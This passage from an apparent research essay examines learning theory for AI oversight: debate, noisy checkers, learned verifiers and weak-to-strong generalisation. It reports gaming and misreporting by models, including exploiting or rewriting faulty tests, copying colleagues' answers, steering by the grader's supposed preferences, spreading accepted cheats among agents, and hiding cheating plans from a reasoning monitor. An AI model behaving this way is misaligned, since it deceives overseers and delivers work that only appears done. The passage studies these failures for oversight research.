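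The theorem's main conditions include robustness. The checker must also usually read the whole description of the computation once beforehand, which takes time roughly proportional to its size. This is worthwhile if the checker will verify the same computation on many inputs. Because the checker needs a description of the task, the protocol doesn't help with tasks that only the AI knows how to do.

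The third condition is that no memory survives a rewind. The guarantee fails if the AI can write to a file, send a message to another system or leave any other trace that the rewind doesn't erase. Even access to a clock could break the guarantee, because the AI could then tell the first question from the fiftieth. An overseer could meet this condition for a model on an isolated computer, but probably not for an agent with internet access.

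### One answer or a whole policy

Proof and debate protocols certify a single answer. If their conditions hold, and the opponent in a debate is honest, a dishonest AI can get a false answer accepted only by luck. Learning from counterexamples aims at a policy that is right for every input, but it assumes that the learner cooperates by using and remembering each correction.

In principle, a debate could be used to certify that a policy never makes a mistake. Bob would win by naming one request that the policy handles wrongly, so the debate is a counterexample query in which Bob does the searching. If a cryptographic backdoor hides the error, he will fail to find it, as any other efficient tester would. The protocols for robust computations don't help either, because a single error makes the claim false. They could certify that a policy is wrong on fewer than about 1% of a large set of test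 requests, but a checker can find that out by random testing.

If an assistant handled 100 million requests a day and certifying each answer separately took 76 human judgements, people would have to make 7.6 billion judgements a day. The researchers who proposed debate mainly intended it for training. Irving and colleagues suggest not running debates once the model is in use. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras would keep the second AI but not the human judge, and would trust an answer unless that AI objected. Without the judge, the guarantee no longer covers the answers users receive.

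The two approaches can still work together. A certified answer is a reliable reply to a membership query, even if the checker couldn't have judged the answer unaided. A learner could therefore get true labels from a weak checker on tasks the checker can't do, as long as the AI supplies the evidence. If the evidence is missing or flawed, the checker learns only that this attempt failed, because the answer could still be correct.

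## When the checker's verdicts are wrong

A checker that misses an error ends the loop too early, but one that objects to something correct can do more lasting damage because the learner acts on the objection.

In the cut-off example, the assistant should answer requests with a severity of up to 700. The learner proposes 512. The checker should object that the assistant wrongly refuses some request between 513 and 700. Instead, it misreads a harmless request of severity 400 and says the assistant should have refused it. The learner then crosses off every cut-off of 400 or more, including the correct one. Because this kind of learner never restores a candidate it has crossed off, later feedback can't bring 700 back.

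Suppose every later verdict is true. The assistant next proposes 200, and the checker replies that it should have answered a request of severity 201. If each correction removes as few candidates as possible, eight corrections take the assistant to 399, the last cut-off on its list. The checker then objects that the assistant should have answered a request of severity 400, which leaves no candidates. The empty list shows that something is wrong, but not which of the ten answers was false.

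If the checker mistakenly believes that every request of severity 400 or more is harmful, no contradiction appears. The loop ends at 399 with the checker's approval, and the record looks the same as that of a successful run.

### Asking more than once

A learner can tolerate occasional false answers by reducing a cut-off's weight instead of eliminating it. Suppose each cut-off starts with a weight of 1, and the learner halves the weight of every cut-off that an answer contradicts. It proposes the majority vote by weight. Each correction contradicts cut-offs that hold at least half the total weight, so the total falls by at least a quarter. If k answers are false, the right cut-off still has a weight of at least 1/2^k. The learner therefore receives at most about 2.4 × (10 + k) corrections, which is 26 if one answer is false.

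In 1976 Stanisław Ulam asked how many yes-or-no questions it takes to find a number between one and a million if one answer may be a lie. For 1,024 numbers, ten questions are enough when every answer is true. With q questions and at most one lie, each number can produce q + 1 different sequences of answers, one without a lie and one for each place the lie could fall. No two numbers can share a sequence, so 1,024 × (q + 1) can be at most 2^q, which requires at least 14 questions. Andrzej Pelc proved in 1987 that 14 are enough. Asking each question twice, and a third time if the answers conflict, would take up to 21.

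Repeating each judgement and taking a majority vote works well when errors are independent. If a reviewer is wrong 10% of the time, the chance that ten verdicts in a row are all correct is only 35%. If five such reviewers vote on each verdict, that chance rises to 92%, and with nine reviewers it rises to 99%. But voting removes only the errors that vary from one judgement to the next, so if fifty reviewers share a misconception, they will all confirm it.

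Two results from 1988 show how much more harm adversarial errors can do than random ones. Angluin and Philip Laird proved that a learner can cope with labels that are wrong at random almost half the time, if it has enough labels. The number it needs grows as 1/(1 − 2η)², where η is the fraction of labels that are wrong, so a rate of 40% requires 25 times as many labels as a rate near zero. Michael Kearns and Ming Li considered an adversary who may replace a fraction of the examples with anything. To guarantee that the learner's own error rate is at most ε, that fraction must be below ε/(1 + ε). For a 1% error rate, fewer than 1% of the examples can be malicious, and more data does not raise that limit.

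Some of a checker's errors are permanent, meaning it gives the same wrong verdict every time it sees the same case. In 1997 Angluin and three colleagues studied learners whose membership queries could have permanently wrong answers on a limited set of cases. For some simple classes, the learner could still find the target efficiently, because the counterexamples to its whole proposals were always true and exposed the false answers. An overseer with two sources of feedback can use one to correct the other only if at least one is reliable where the other fails.

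### Debating before an unknown judge

The debate protocols described earlier cover the case where both debaters argue well before a known judge. Lechner and colleagues study how the debaters could learn to do that. They argue that an AI's advantage over people probably comes less from computing power than from having learned facts that people have not.

In each round of their model, Alice predicts the answer to a new yes-or-no question, she and Bob exchange arguments, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters know the class of possible judges, but not which one they face. For each possible judge, every question has one right answer, which is the one Alice can defend against any reply from Bob. A mistake is a round in which Alice predicts the wrong answer. The debaters don't find out which predictions were mistakes, because nobody tells them the right answer and a verdict can favour the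 wrong one if they argue badly.

Training each debater only to win can fail in this setting. Suppose there is one question and Alice has two possible arguments. The judge gives the right answer whatever Bob says if she uses the good argument, but adopts whichever answer Bob names if she uses the bad one. Suppose also that Bob always names Alice's answer. He loses every round, but so would any Bob against a perfect Alice, so his worst-case losses are no higher than any other Bob's. If Alice starts with the wrong answer and the bad argument, she keeps winning and never changes. This happens a quarter of the time, so the pair is wrong in at least a quarter of all rounds on average.

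Lechner and colleagues propose scoring Bob by his *regret*, which counts only losses in rounds he could have won. If Bob has no regret, he objects whenever an objection would succeed, and Alice then makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average in this example. In general, the number of mistakes is at most the sum of the two debaters' regrets, because whenever Alice predicts the wrong answer, either the verdict goes against her or Bob has failed to refute something he could have refuted.

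Even this objective does not guarantee learning. In another example, one question recurs, and the debaters do not know its answer at first. The judge always answers it correctly, whatever they say. There are also unlimited other questions, and the answer to each is no. To defend "no", Alice must choose the right one of two arguments, and which one is right varies unpredictably between questions. Debaters who cooperate make at most one mistake, because they say no to all the other questions and learn the recurring question's answer from its first verdict. Opposed debaters who each minimise their worst-case regret can be wrong in half of all rounds.

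The second half of that result shows that opposed debaters can achieve optimal worst-case regret without learning, but it doesn't show that opposition prevents them from learning. On a run of new questions, any Alice loses half her debates because she has to guess which argument will work. An Alice who tosses a coin every time the recurring question appears has the same worst-case regret, so she counts as optimal. An Alice who remembers the first verdict is also optimal, and she would make at most one mistake on that question.

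Lechner and colleagues suggest that training with cooperating debaters deserves more attention. But in oversight, the main reason to have two debaters is that Bob exposes Alice when she is dishonest, and cooperation gives that up. Their cooperating pair acts as one learner whose goal is to find the truth, and a developer who could count on that would have less need for a debate.

### How a few misjudged debates can mislead the learner

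Lechner and colleagues also let the judge give a false verdict in up to k rounds. In one of their examples, every question has the same answer, and each question has four possible pairs of arguments, three of which lead the judge to the right answer and one to the wrong answer. Debaters who choose their arguments at random and predict the majority of past verdicts make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long they continue.

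If the judge misjudges a random third of the debates, always in favour of the wrong answer, the right answer wins three-quarters of the remaining two-thirds, which is half of all debates. The verdicts are then no more informative than coin tosses, so no strategy can predict better than chance, and the debaters are wrong half the time.

The damage can be much greater when the debaters have to search for a decisive argument. Suppose they have 40 arguments about a single question. Either none persuades the judge and the right answer is no, or exactly one does and the right answer is yes. Each debate can test two arguments, so 20 debates can test them all. If the debaters alternate between predicting yes and no during those debates, they make ten mistakes. Ten is the example's *debate learning dimension* d, which is to cooperating debaters what the Littlestone dimension is to ordinary learners.

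Suppose the judge wrongly dismisses the persuasive argument the first five times it comes up. The debaters can then rule out an argument only after it has failed six times, so the search takes up to 120 debates, and debaters who keep alternating make up to 60 mistakes. A better strategy would not help much, because Lechner and colleagues prove that k misjudged rounds can force a number of mistakes that grows in proportion to k × d.

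They also give a strategy that makes at most 16 × k × d mistakes on average. It runs 4k copies of the learner, sends each verdict to one copy chosen at random, and predicts what most copies predict. At most k copies receive a false verdict, so they cannot outvote the rest.

False labels do far less harm in ordinary online learning, where someone reveals a label after every prediction. For a class of Littlestone dimension L and k false labels, the number of mistakes is at most k plus terms that grow as √(k × L) and L. With a dimension of 10 and 100 false labels, that is about 142, ignoring constant factors, while k × d would be 1,000. The ordinary learner gets a new label every round, so a false one does little harm. In the debate example, most verdicts carry almost no information, and the judge falsified exactly the informative ones.

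Random misjudgements would do less harm, since the debaters could repeat each test and take the majority verdict. More damage comes from a judge who finds a particular true argument hard to believe and rejects it every time, as human judges may well do.

### What it costs to train a checker that never approves an error

If nobody can write a program to check a kind of reasoning, developers can train a model to check it. That model is also a learner, and the concept it must learn is the set of reasoning steps it should accept. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, worked out how many examples such a checker needs.

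The checker needs few training examples if it will only see solutions drawn in the same way as those examples. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of n, the number of candidate checkers, as it does for other learners that study a random sample. With 1,024 candidates, about 1,000 labelled solutions are enough for an error rate of 1% with 95% confidence.

That guarantee no longer holds once an AI responds to the verdicts. If the checker marks step 4 as faulty, the AI can keep rewriting it until the checker accepts a version. The training examples did not include solutions produced this way. The retries also give the AI many chances to make an error that the checker cannot detect.

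A checker that never accepts a faulty solution would be safe however often the AI tried. The learner can build one that accepts a solution only if every remaining candidate checker would accept it. But the number of examples this takes can grow in proportion to n rather than to its logarithm. For example, the solutions to a problem might fall into 1,024 groups, with every solution correct except those in one group. The training examples are all correct solutions. Any group missing from them might be the faulty one, so a perfectly safe checker must reject it. Balcan and colleagues show that with 256 examples or fewer, any checker that accepts at least half the correct solutions has at least a one in three chance of accepting a faulty one.

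The checker needs far fewer examples in two situations. The first is when each problem has only a few correct solutions and the training data includes all of them. Any other solution is then wrong, and the logarithmic count applies again. The second is when a solution is correct whenever it uses only steps from some unknown list of permitted ones. Ten possible steps allow 1,024 such lists, but the checker can safely accept just the steps it has seen in correct solutions. The number of examples it needs therefore grows with the number of possible steps rather than the number of lists.

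### Trading false acceptances for false rejections

Allowing even one false acceptance can make a checker far easier to train. In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) study a checker that judges cases one at a time, with an expert giving the correct answer after each verdict. They limit the number of false acceptances and ask how many mistakes the checker could make in total, counting both false acceptances and false rejections.

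If a checker may make at most k false acceptances, a two-sided version of the Littlestone dimension determines how few mistakes it can guarantee in total. This version also uses a tree of questions, but its branches record whether the checker's mistake was a false acceptance or a false rejection. The dimension is the largest m for which some tree has at least m questions on every path with at most k false acceptances. Some checker keeps its total mistakes to m in every case, and no deterministic checker that stays within the budget of k can guarantee a lower total.

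The table applies this to a checker that must learn which requests an assistant may answer. The figures for single phrases come directly from a result in the paper. The figures for cut-offs follow from the paper's general upper limit, which the 1,024 cut-offs reach exactly.

| False acceptances allowed | Most mistakes in total, 1,024 cut-offs | Most mistakes in total, one forbidden phrase in 1,024 |
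|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 | 1,023 |
| 1 | 44 | 1 |
| 2 | 18 | 1 |
| 3 | 12 | 1 |
| 4 | 11 | 1 |
| 5 or more | 10 | 1 |

A checker that may never approve a forbidden phrase has to reject every phrase until the expert has cleared it. If it may make one false acceptance, it can approve everything until it reaches the forbidden phrase. Balcan and colleagues also assign a weight to each kind of mistake, and in the single-phrase example the cautious checker is better only if one false acceptance is worse than 1,023 false rejections. That may well be true of a phrase that would unlock instructions for a weapon.

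For some infinite classes, there is no such choice. Balcan and colleagues describe one in which a checker allowed too few false acceptances can be forced to make an unlimited number of false rejections.

A false rejection does little harm if the AI can try again, and retrying is how a learned checker can improve a weak AI. If a solution has 20 steps and the AI has an even chance of getting each one right, it will write a fully correct solution about once in a million attempts. If a reliable checker judges every step and the AI retries after each rejection, up to 16 tries per step, or 320 in all, are enough to give it a 99% chance of finishing.

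With a learned checker, the combined system outputs either a solution or "I don't know". Balcan and colleagues give an upper bound on how often it outputs a wrong solution, and the bound depends on the checker's limit on false acceptances. If that limit is zero, the system never outputs a wrong solution. False rejections make it output "I don't know" more often. The checker doesn't help an AI that has no realistic chance of finding the next step, because it can only select from what the AI produces.

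The checker also needs to train on what happens after it makes mistakes. Suppose an AI becomes more likely to propose a certain faulty step after someone wrongly rejects its work. A checker trained only on recordings of a perfect expert never sees this, because the expert never rejects correct work. For one such class, Balcan and colleagues prove that a checker trained on recordings must either reject a constant share of correct work or accept errors at a rate of order d/m, where m is the number of training examples and d measures the size of the class. Interactive training lowers the false acceptance rate to about 1/m.

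Both papers assume that the training labels are correct. The expert can stop judging once the checker is trained, but the checker will learn any error that the expert makes consistently.

### How well people judge a model's answers

Two experiments in *Confirmation bias* tested how well people judge a model's answers in fields they don't know. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. Each question had two possible answers, and the experimenters chose the questions so that the model was right on exactly three quarters of them. Anyone who always accepted the model's answer would therefore score 75%.

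In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, gave a probability for their answer, and then questioned GPT-3.5 before deciding again. Half first read a model's arguments for both answers. Participants scored 55% on their own and 71% after talking to the model, significantly below the 75% they would have got by always accepting its answers. Reading both arguments made no significant difference to overall accuracy, but those who read them moved less towards the model's answer. They also did better on the questions it got wrong, though this finding is weaker evidence because it came from an exploratory analysis.

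In 72 conversations, participants reached the right answer even though the model had originally given the wrong one. In 40 of these, they drew out contradictions or useful information by asking in different ways. In another 20, the model simply gave the right answer this time. A model that was consistently wrong, or that lied competently, would have contradicted itself less.

In the second experiment, people had much more time and better tools. Each of 106 freelancers answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read an answer written by GPT-4 and then researched it online for about 20 minutes, without using other AI systems. Half also received a list of points to check, which GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer. Those with the list scored 73% and those without it 74%, which was not a significant difference. Experts thought only about 40% of the points were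 likely to be useful.

Doing research made people more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, probably because they found support for some of its claims and took this as support for its conclusion. A group of ten who did the research without seeing any AI answer also scored 73%, and two of them scored higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment. Ten people are too few for a firm comparison, but the result gives no sign that seeing the answer helped.

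In an earlier and more encouraging study by Samuel Bowman and colleagues (2022), people working with a model did better than either did alone. *Confirmation bias* reanalyses the study's data and finds that, on factual questions, people were less likely to be right if they continued the conversation past the first exchange. This is consistent with people giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the model's. That strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't, and current models know far more than those in any of these studies.

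For a learner, the main problem is that people tend to be wrong when the model is wrong. If reviewers are wrong because they have all read the same persuasive answer, adding more reviewers will not help much. An overseer would do better to have some reviewers form their own view before they see the model's answer. But the experiments did not test majority votes, and their questions had only two possible answers, so they are not direct evidence about how panels judge longer work.

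### Learning more than the teacher knows

Researchers working on *weak-to-strong generalisation* hope that a strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's judgements will learn what the supervisor meant without copying its mistakes. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in 2023 by training GPT-4 on labels from a model of about GPT-2's ability, which stood in for the human supervisor. GPT-4 reached roughly the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks when the training method also reinforced GPT-4's own confident answers. The gains were much smaller when the task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer.

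The cut-off example shows how a student can outdo its supervisor. Suppose the supervisor labels one request of each severity and gets a random quarter of the labels wrong. The student looks for the cut-off that fits the most labels. The correct cut-off, 700, and a cut-off of 750 disagree about 50 requests, so 750 fits at least as well only if 25 or more of those 50 labels are wrong, which has about a one in 8,000 chance. The student will usually end up very close to 700, so it will be right far more often than the supervisor, which is right 75% of the time.

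Now suppose a supervisor thinks the cut-off is 600 and labels every request accordingly. Only the 100 requests from 601 to 700 get false labels, so this supervisor is right about 90% of the time. But the student learns a cut-off of exactly 600 and repeats all of the supervisor's errors, so it ends up worse than the student of the less accurate supervisor.

The first student succeeded because it could only propose cut-offs. A student that could follow any rule for the 1,024 severities could also copy every false label. A large neural network usually has that much freedom, so something else must lead it to the simpler rule. Marko Medvedev and colleagues proved in 2025, for simple two-layer networks, that a large student can outdo a small teacher even if it can copy the teacher exactly. The method is to stop the student's training before it fits the teacher's errors. They also proved limits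 on how much the student can gain.

Weak-to-strong generalisation should therefore correct errors that are scattered, or that are harder for the student to reproduce than the truth. It is unlikely to correct errors that follow a simple pattern, such as believing whichever answer the model argued for. Burns and colleagues warned that future models might be good at imitating human errors, which would make the results of their experiments with small models as supervisors too optimistic. The human experiments give some reason to take this warning seriously, because if people tend to approve a model's own wrong answers, training on their verdicts reinforces those errors.

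*Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, a blog post by Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposes using the method with other forms of oversight. For example, people could judge a set of debates, and a strong model could learn from their verdicts how to judge new ones. Leike also suggests using the method as an independent check, where developers would train a model some other way and compare its claims with those of a copy trained to generalise from human labels.

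Leike is wary of relying on it alone, because developers would be taking a "leap of faith on generalization" on questions that nobody can check. A very capable model might recognise those questions and behave differently on them. Developers can measure how far a student surpasses its supervisor only on questions whose true answers they have. A good result on these questions is evidence about others only if the supervisor makes the same kind of errors on both and the student avoids them for the same kind of reasons.

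## Whether a trained model behaves like the learner in the theory

The learner in the theory is a procedure designed to stay consistent with every correction it has received, search a known class of rules, and make each proposal in order to find the target. Training does not guarantee that a model will do any of this, so researchers have to find out by experiment how far it does.

### Keeping to past corrections

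A learner that forgets past corrections may never finish. Experiments by Liu and colleagues with language models and regular expressions give some idea of how serious this problem is. The model started with a few labelled strings and had to find the pattern behind them. Whenever it proposed a wrong pattern, the teacher added up to 250 strings that the pattern misclassified, for at most 12 rounds. These corrections all stayed in the model's prompt, so it didn't have to memorise them, but it still sometimes proposed patterns that contradicted them.

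Most of the improvement on the hardest patterns came from the counterexamples. In the simpler of the two sets, where these patterns nest repetition four levels deep, counterexamples raised success from 3.2% to 23.8%. Success rose to 38.1% with two further steps, in which software checked each new pattern against the record and returned it with a list of the examples it got wrong, and the model had to explain what had failed before trying again. In the other set, counterexamples alone raised success to 68.5%, close to the final 74.1%.

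The software check seems to have helped more than the explanations. On patterns two levels deep, removing the explanations cut success from 86% to 76%, while removing the check cut it to 67%. The check also gave the model extra attempts, so its benefit may not have come entirely from better consistency. But the model did no better when it wrote ten patterns at once and the software kept the best than it did with counterexamples alone. Each figure comes from only 21 runs.

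Small lapses matter because the theory requires a proposal to fit every correction at once. If a model had a 99% chance of respecting each past correction, independently of the others, its proposal would fit all of 100 corrections 37% of the time and all of 250 only 8% of the time. An overseer can detect such lapses, though not prevent them, by keeping every past counterexample as a test and running all of them on each new version of the model.

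The form of the corrections also made a large difference. A teacher can report S2#run and S8#run as two errors, or report S[0-9]#run, which covers all ten strings with a digit in that place. With grouped counterexamples, success rose from 48% to 86% on patterns two levels deep and from 52% to 76% on those three levels deep. A weak checker may be unable to supply grouped counterexamples, because it has to know that all ten strings are wrong, not just the one it noticed.

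### Which of the remaining rules training picks

Liu and colleagues told the model which symbols and operations a pattern could contain, so it knew the class of possible patterns. This was the most useful part of the prompt. For patterns one level deep, describing the allowed syntax and the answer format raised success from 14% to 71%. Nobody can write a similar description of the behaviours open to a large neural network, and training doesn't go through them one by one. Many behaviours fit the corrections, so the result depends heavily on which one training happens to reach.

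Zouak and colleagues trained a small model only on counterexamples, and it stopped recognising true theorems when given the prompt used in training. The same thing happened in all four training runs and with a model from another family. Even when they asked the small model directly whether each theorem was true or false, it called 70% of the true ones false, compared with 2.6% before training. But a perfectly consistent learner could also have adopted the rule "every statement is false", because it fits all 1,000 training examples. Gold's learners have the same difficulty when they see examples of only one kind.

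Further training by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score, repaired the damage far better when the model got no partial credit for counterexamples that met only some of the conditions. Partial credit made a bad guess score higher than admitting failure, whereas the two otherwise scored the same. Both versions of the training used the same false statements, so the difference came from the scoring rule, which the theory of counterexamples leaves out.

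### Counterexamples that the learner writes itself

A model can also supply some of its own corrections. Verus, a tool that checks proofs about Rust programs, often reports little more than the claim it could not establish when a proof fails. In *Curriculum Proof Repair with Learned Counterexamples*, Sun, Yang and Pei (2026) trained a model to respond by writing a concrete case in which the claim is false, and then to repair the proof.

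One program searches a list of share prices for the largest profit from buying on one day and selling later. Its faulty proof included the claim that, before the program had read any prices, the best profit found so far, 0, was at least as large as any profit in the whole list. The model's counterexample was the prices 5, 3 and 7, where buying at 5 and selling at 7 earns 2. The fix is to limit the claim to prices the program has already read.

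On 471 problems, a version of the model that reasoned in free form repaired 39.3% of the proofs, and a version that wrote a counterexample first repaired 50.5%. Reinforcement learning, with a bonus for proving claims in a sensible order, raised this to 61.6%. But on 53 tasks from systems software, the counterexample format lowered success from 15.1% to 9.4%. The counterexamples may be false, because training rewarded them only for leading to a successful repair. This does little harm here because Verus still checks the final proof.

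An easier way to satisfy Verus is to change the program or weaken its specification until the proof goes through. Sun and colleagues gave no reward for repairs that did either. Without that rule, training could have favoured a model that got proofs accepted and left the user with a different program.

### Finding the target and gaining acceptance

Training strengthens whatever behaviour the checker accepts, whereas in the theory the checker's acceptance is only a sign that the learner has found the target.

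Suppose an AI has to write a program that identifies leap years, and the checker has a correct calendar for the years 1901 to 2099. Under the full rule, a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, unless it is divisible by 100 and not by 400. A shorter rule counts every year divisible by 4 as a leap year. Both rules are right about all 199 years in the calendar, including 2000, but only the full rule is right about 1900 and 2100.

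The checker will never object to either rule, so a learner that has followed every correction may propose either one. The theory gives no reason to expect the full rule, and a learner that prefers simple rules will choose the short one.

Suppose someone extends the calendar back to 1900 and wrongly marks it as a leap year, as Microsoft Excel does. The short rule still passes every check, but the full rule fails one. If training rewards programs for passing, it now favours the wrong rule.

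A third program could copy its answers from the checker's calendar and guess for years the calendar doesn't cover. Nobody could distinguish it from the full rule by its answers for 1901 to 2099. But altering an entry in the calendar would change the copying program's answer and not the full rule's.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues applied a similar test to AI models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). They call a model *reward-seeking* if its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. According to the first copy's documents, graders reward one style of code and OpenAI's leadership prefers another. The second copy's documents reversed the two preferences. If each copy then writes code in the style its grader supposedly rewards, its beliefs about the grader must be affecting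 its code.

This test compared successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. The tendency to side with the grader grew over the run, while preferences among other authorities changed much less. In one honesty test, the model could finish its task only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The late version's honesty depended far more than the early version's on what it believed the grader rewarded. In a separate example, a late version was supposed to give a random odd number but answered 4 when its input also contained a stray note about a grader that rewarded even numbers.

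The method seems sound, because when Højmark and colleagues trained models to please a particular authority, the test identified that authority. But the trend is weak evidence about the models that companies release, because it comes from a single training run and from versions that had not yet had safety training. Højmark and colleagues also raise the possibility that a correction changes only what a model believes the grader rewards. That would be worrying for oversight, because the model's answers would then improve wherever it expected grading, and perhaps nowhere else.

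### Passing tests without doing the task

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often models satisfy a check without doing the task as described. It altered the tests for programming tasks so that they contradicted the written description. The models were told to follow the description, so any program that passed the tests had broken the rules. When the change affected a single expected result, GPT-5 passed 76% of tasks from large software projects but only 2.9% of short, self-contained problems.

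When the models could see which tests had failed and submit again, their average success on the original project tasks rose from 80% to 83%, but their cheating on impossible ones rose from 33% to 38%. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, though it lowered success on the original tasks. Letting a model stop and report that a task was faulty cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% on project tasks whose tests contradicted each other, but it helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. The learner in the theory notices when no candidate fits all the answers it has received, whereas a model under pressure to submit something may need an explicit way to report this.

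The wording of instructions also affects how often a model cheats. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose instruction and 1% of the time under a strict instruction to stop and explain any faulty test. The loosest instruction was to write a program that passed all the tests, so a model that cheated to pass them was arguably doing as it was told.

Reinforcement learning can make the problem worse. *SpecBench* (2026) reports that, on a benchmark by Thaman, it raised the rate of exploiting flaws from 0.6% to 13.9%. *SpecBench* itself has agents build whole programs, from small file readers to operating system kernels, and compares their results on visible tests with their results on hidden tests.

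Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CheatBench* that a model facing a contradictory test may repair it openly, which is not really cheating. Their tasks instead look solvable and offer a chance to cheat, such as a colleague's answers in a nearby folder. Averaged over ten kinds of task, cheating rates ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7, with GPT-6 Astra at 47%. Even Opus 5.5 cheated in 62% of the mathematical research tasks.

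These rates depend heavily on what a benchmark counts as cheating. GPT-5, which cheated often on ImpossibleBench's software projects, never cheated on CheatBench's software tasks, where cheating meant looking for an existing fix. But it cheated every time it had to factor a large number without writing code. A low rate on one benchmark is therefore poor evidence about other kinds of work.

It is also unclear whether more capable models cheat more. Phan and colleagues found that two older models cheated less than newer ones on the same tasks, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw no such trend in its tests of hacking skills. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model cheated some of the time, and suggests that the details of training matter as well as capability. GPT-5.4's rate was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested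 by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

### Rejected work that other agents copy

In the theory, the learner never repeats a proposal that the checker has rejected. But when AI agents share their work, a rejected proposal may remain where other agents can see it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments, mostly with OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. The agents worked on problems from ImpossibleBench, with instructions that forbade them from getting around the faulty test. The table gives results from several of the experiments.

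| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty record of teammates' work | 6% |
| An empty record, and a statement that work passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| A teammate's cheat, which an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
| A teammate's cheat marked as accepted, with a note that an audit had reversed this | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat marked as accepted | 96% |

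The statement in the second row specified only what would count as success, with no hint about how to cheat, which suggests that these agents were aiming at acceptance to some extent. The 34% is harder to reconcile with the theory, because the reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats and a third of the agents who saw its verdicts still cheated. One likely reason is that no correct program could pass the faulty test, so the cheat was the only example of code that did.

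None of this involved training, so it shows how agents respond to what they read, not what they learn permanently. Vaid leaves open whether accepted cheats would have a lasting effect if they entered a training set. The behaviour is also not universal, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Warnings also reduced cheating. After seeing one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated, but only 12 did so when an honest teammate had posted a warning, and 2 when there were two warnings.

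### How far broad checks help

Someone could reply that benchmarks like these are designed to find unintended behaviour, and that training mostly favours the intended behaviour when the checks cover enough cases. A program that passes a thousand varied tests without doing the task has to store or look up a thousand answers, and doing the task is often simpler.

There is some evidence that a trained model behaves like the learner in the theory. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the model tended to write long patterns that fitted little beyond the strings it had seen when it had seen only a few. As counterexamples accumulated, such patterns became harder to write, and the model moved to more general ones. Telling the model to prefer simple patterns made little difference to the final results.

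Zouak and colleagues used a program's verdicts as the reward, so training would have rewarded the model for exploiting any weakness in that program. The human audit of the program's decisions found no sign of exploitation. The model's score also rose from 83% to 88% on school mathematics problems, which were not part of its training. These results are encouraging, but the model had only 4 billion parameters, and a more capable one might have found weaknesses that it missed.

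Broad checks make it harder to pass by memorising answers, but they cannot catch a simple rule that fails only outside their range. The rule that every fourth year is a leap year is simpler than the correct rule, and it would pass any number of tests on years between 1901 and 2099. A policy of following instructions except where nobody can check is only slightly more complicated than following them everywhere. The evidence for broad checks comes from faults the checks could detect, so we can infer little from it about such a policy.

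### Exploiting a test and hiding it

A model may exploit a faulty test openly, in which case anyone who reads the code it writes can find the fault and use it as a counterexample. A model that conceals its behaviour is a harder problem, because it tends to make proposals whose errors the checker will miss. A detection rate measured on ordinary mistakes would then overstate how often the checker catches the model's errors.

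Most of the evidence concerns exploitation. AISI uses the word "cheating" without implying an intention to deceive. When it asked models about their behavior, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and some may have misunderstood the rules. In one CheatBench case, however, Claude Opus 5 knowingly broke the rules, though it left a visible record of doing so. It wrote that using a colleague's protein designs would misrepresent its abilities, then opened the file in its next step.

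A checker can miss even open cheating. Zhong and colleagues had AI monitors look for cheating in records of the models' work. The monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short problems but only 42% to 65% in large software projects.

Training against cheating can also teach a model to hide it. Vaid describes a 2025 experiment in which Bowen Baker and colleagues used a monitor that could detect when a model was planning to cheat by reading its written reasoning. They then made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward. Under strong training pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing the plan in its written reasoning.
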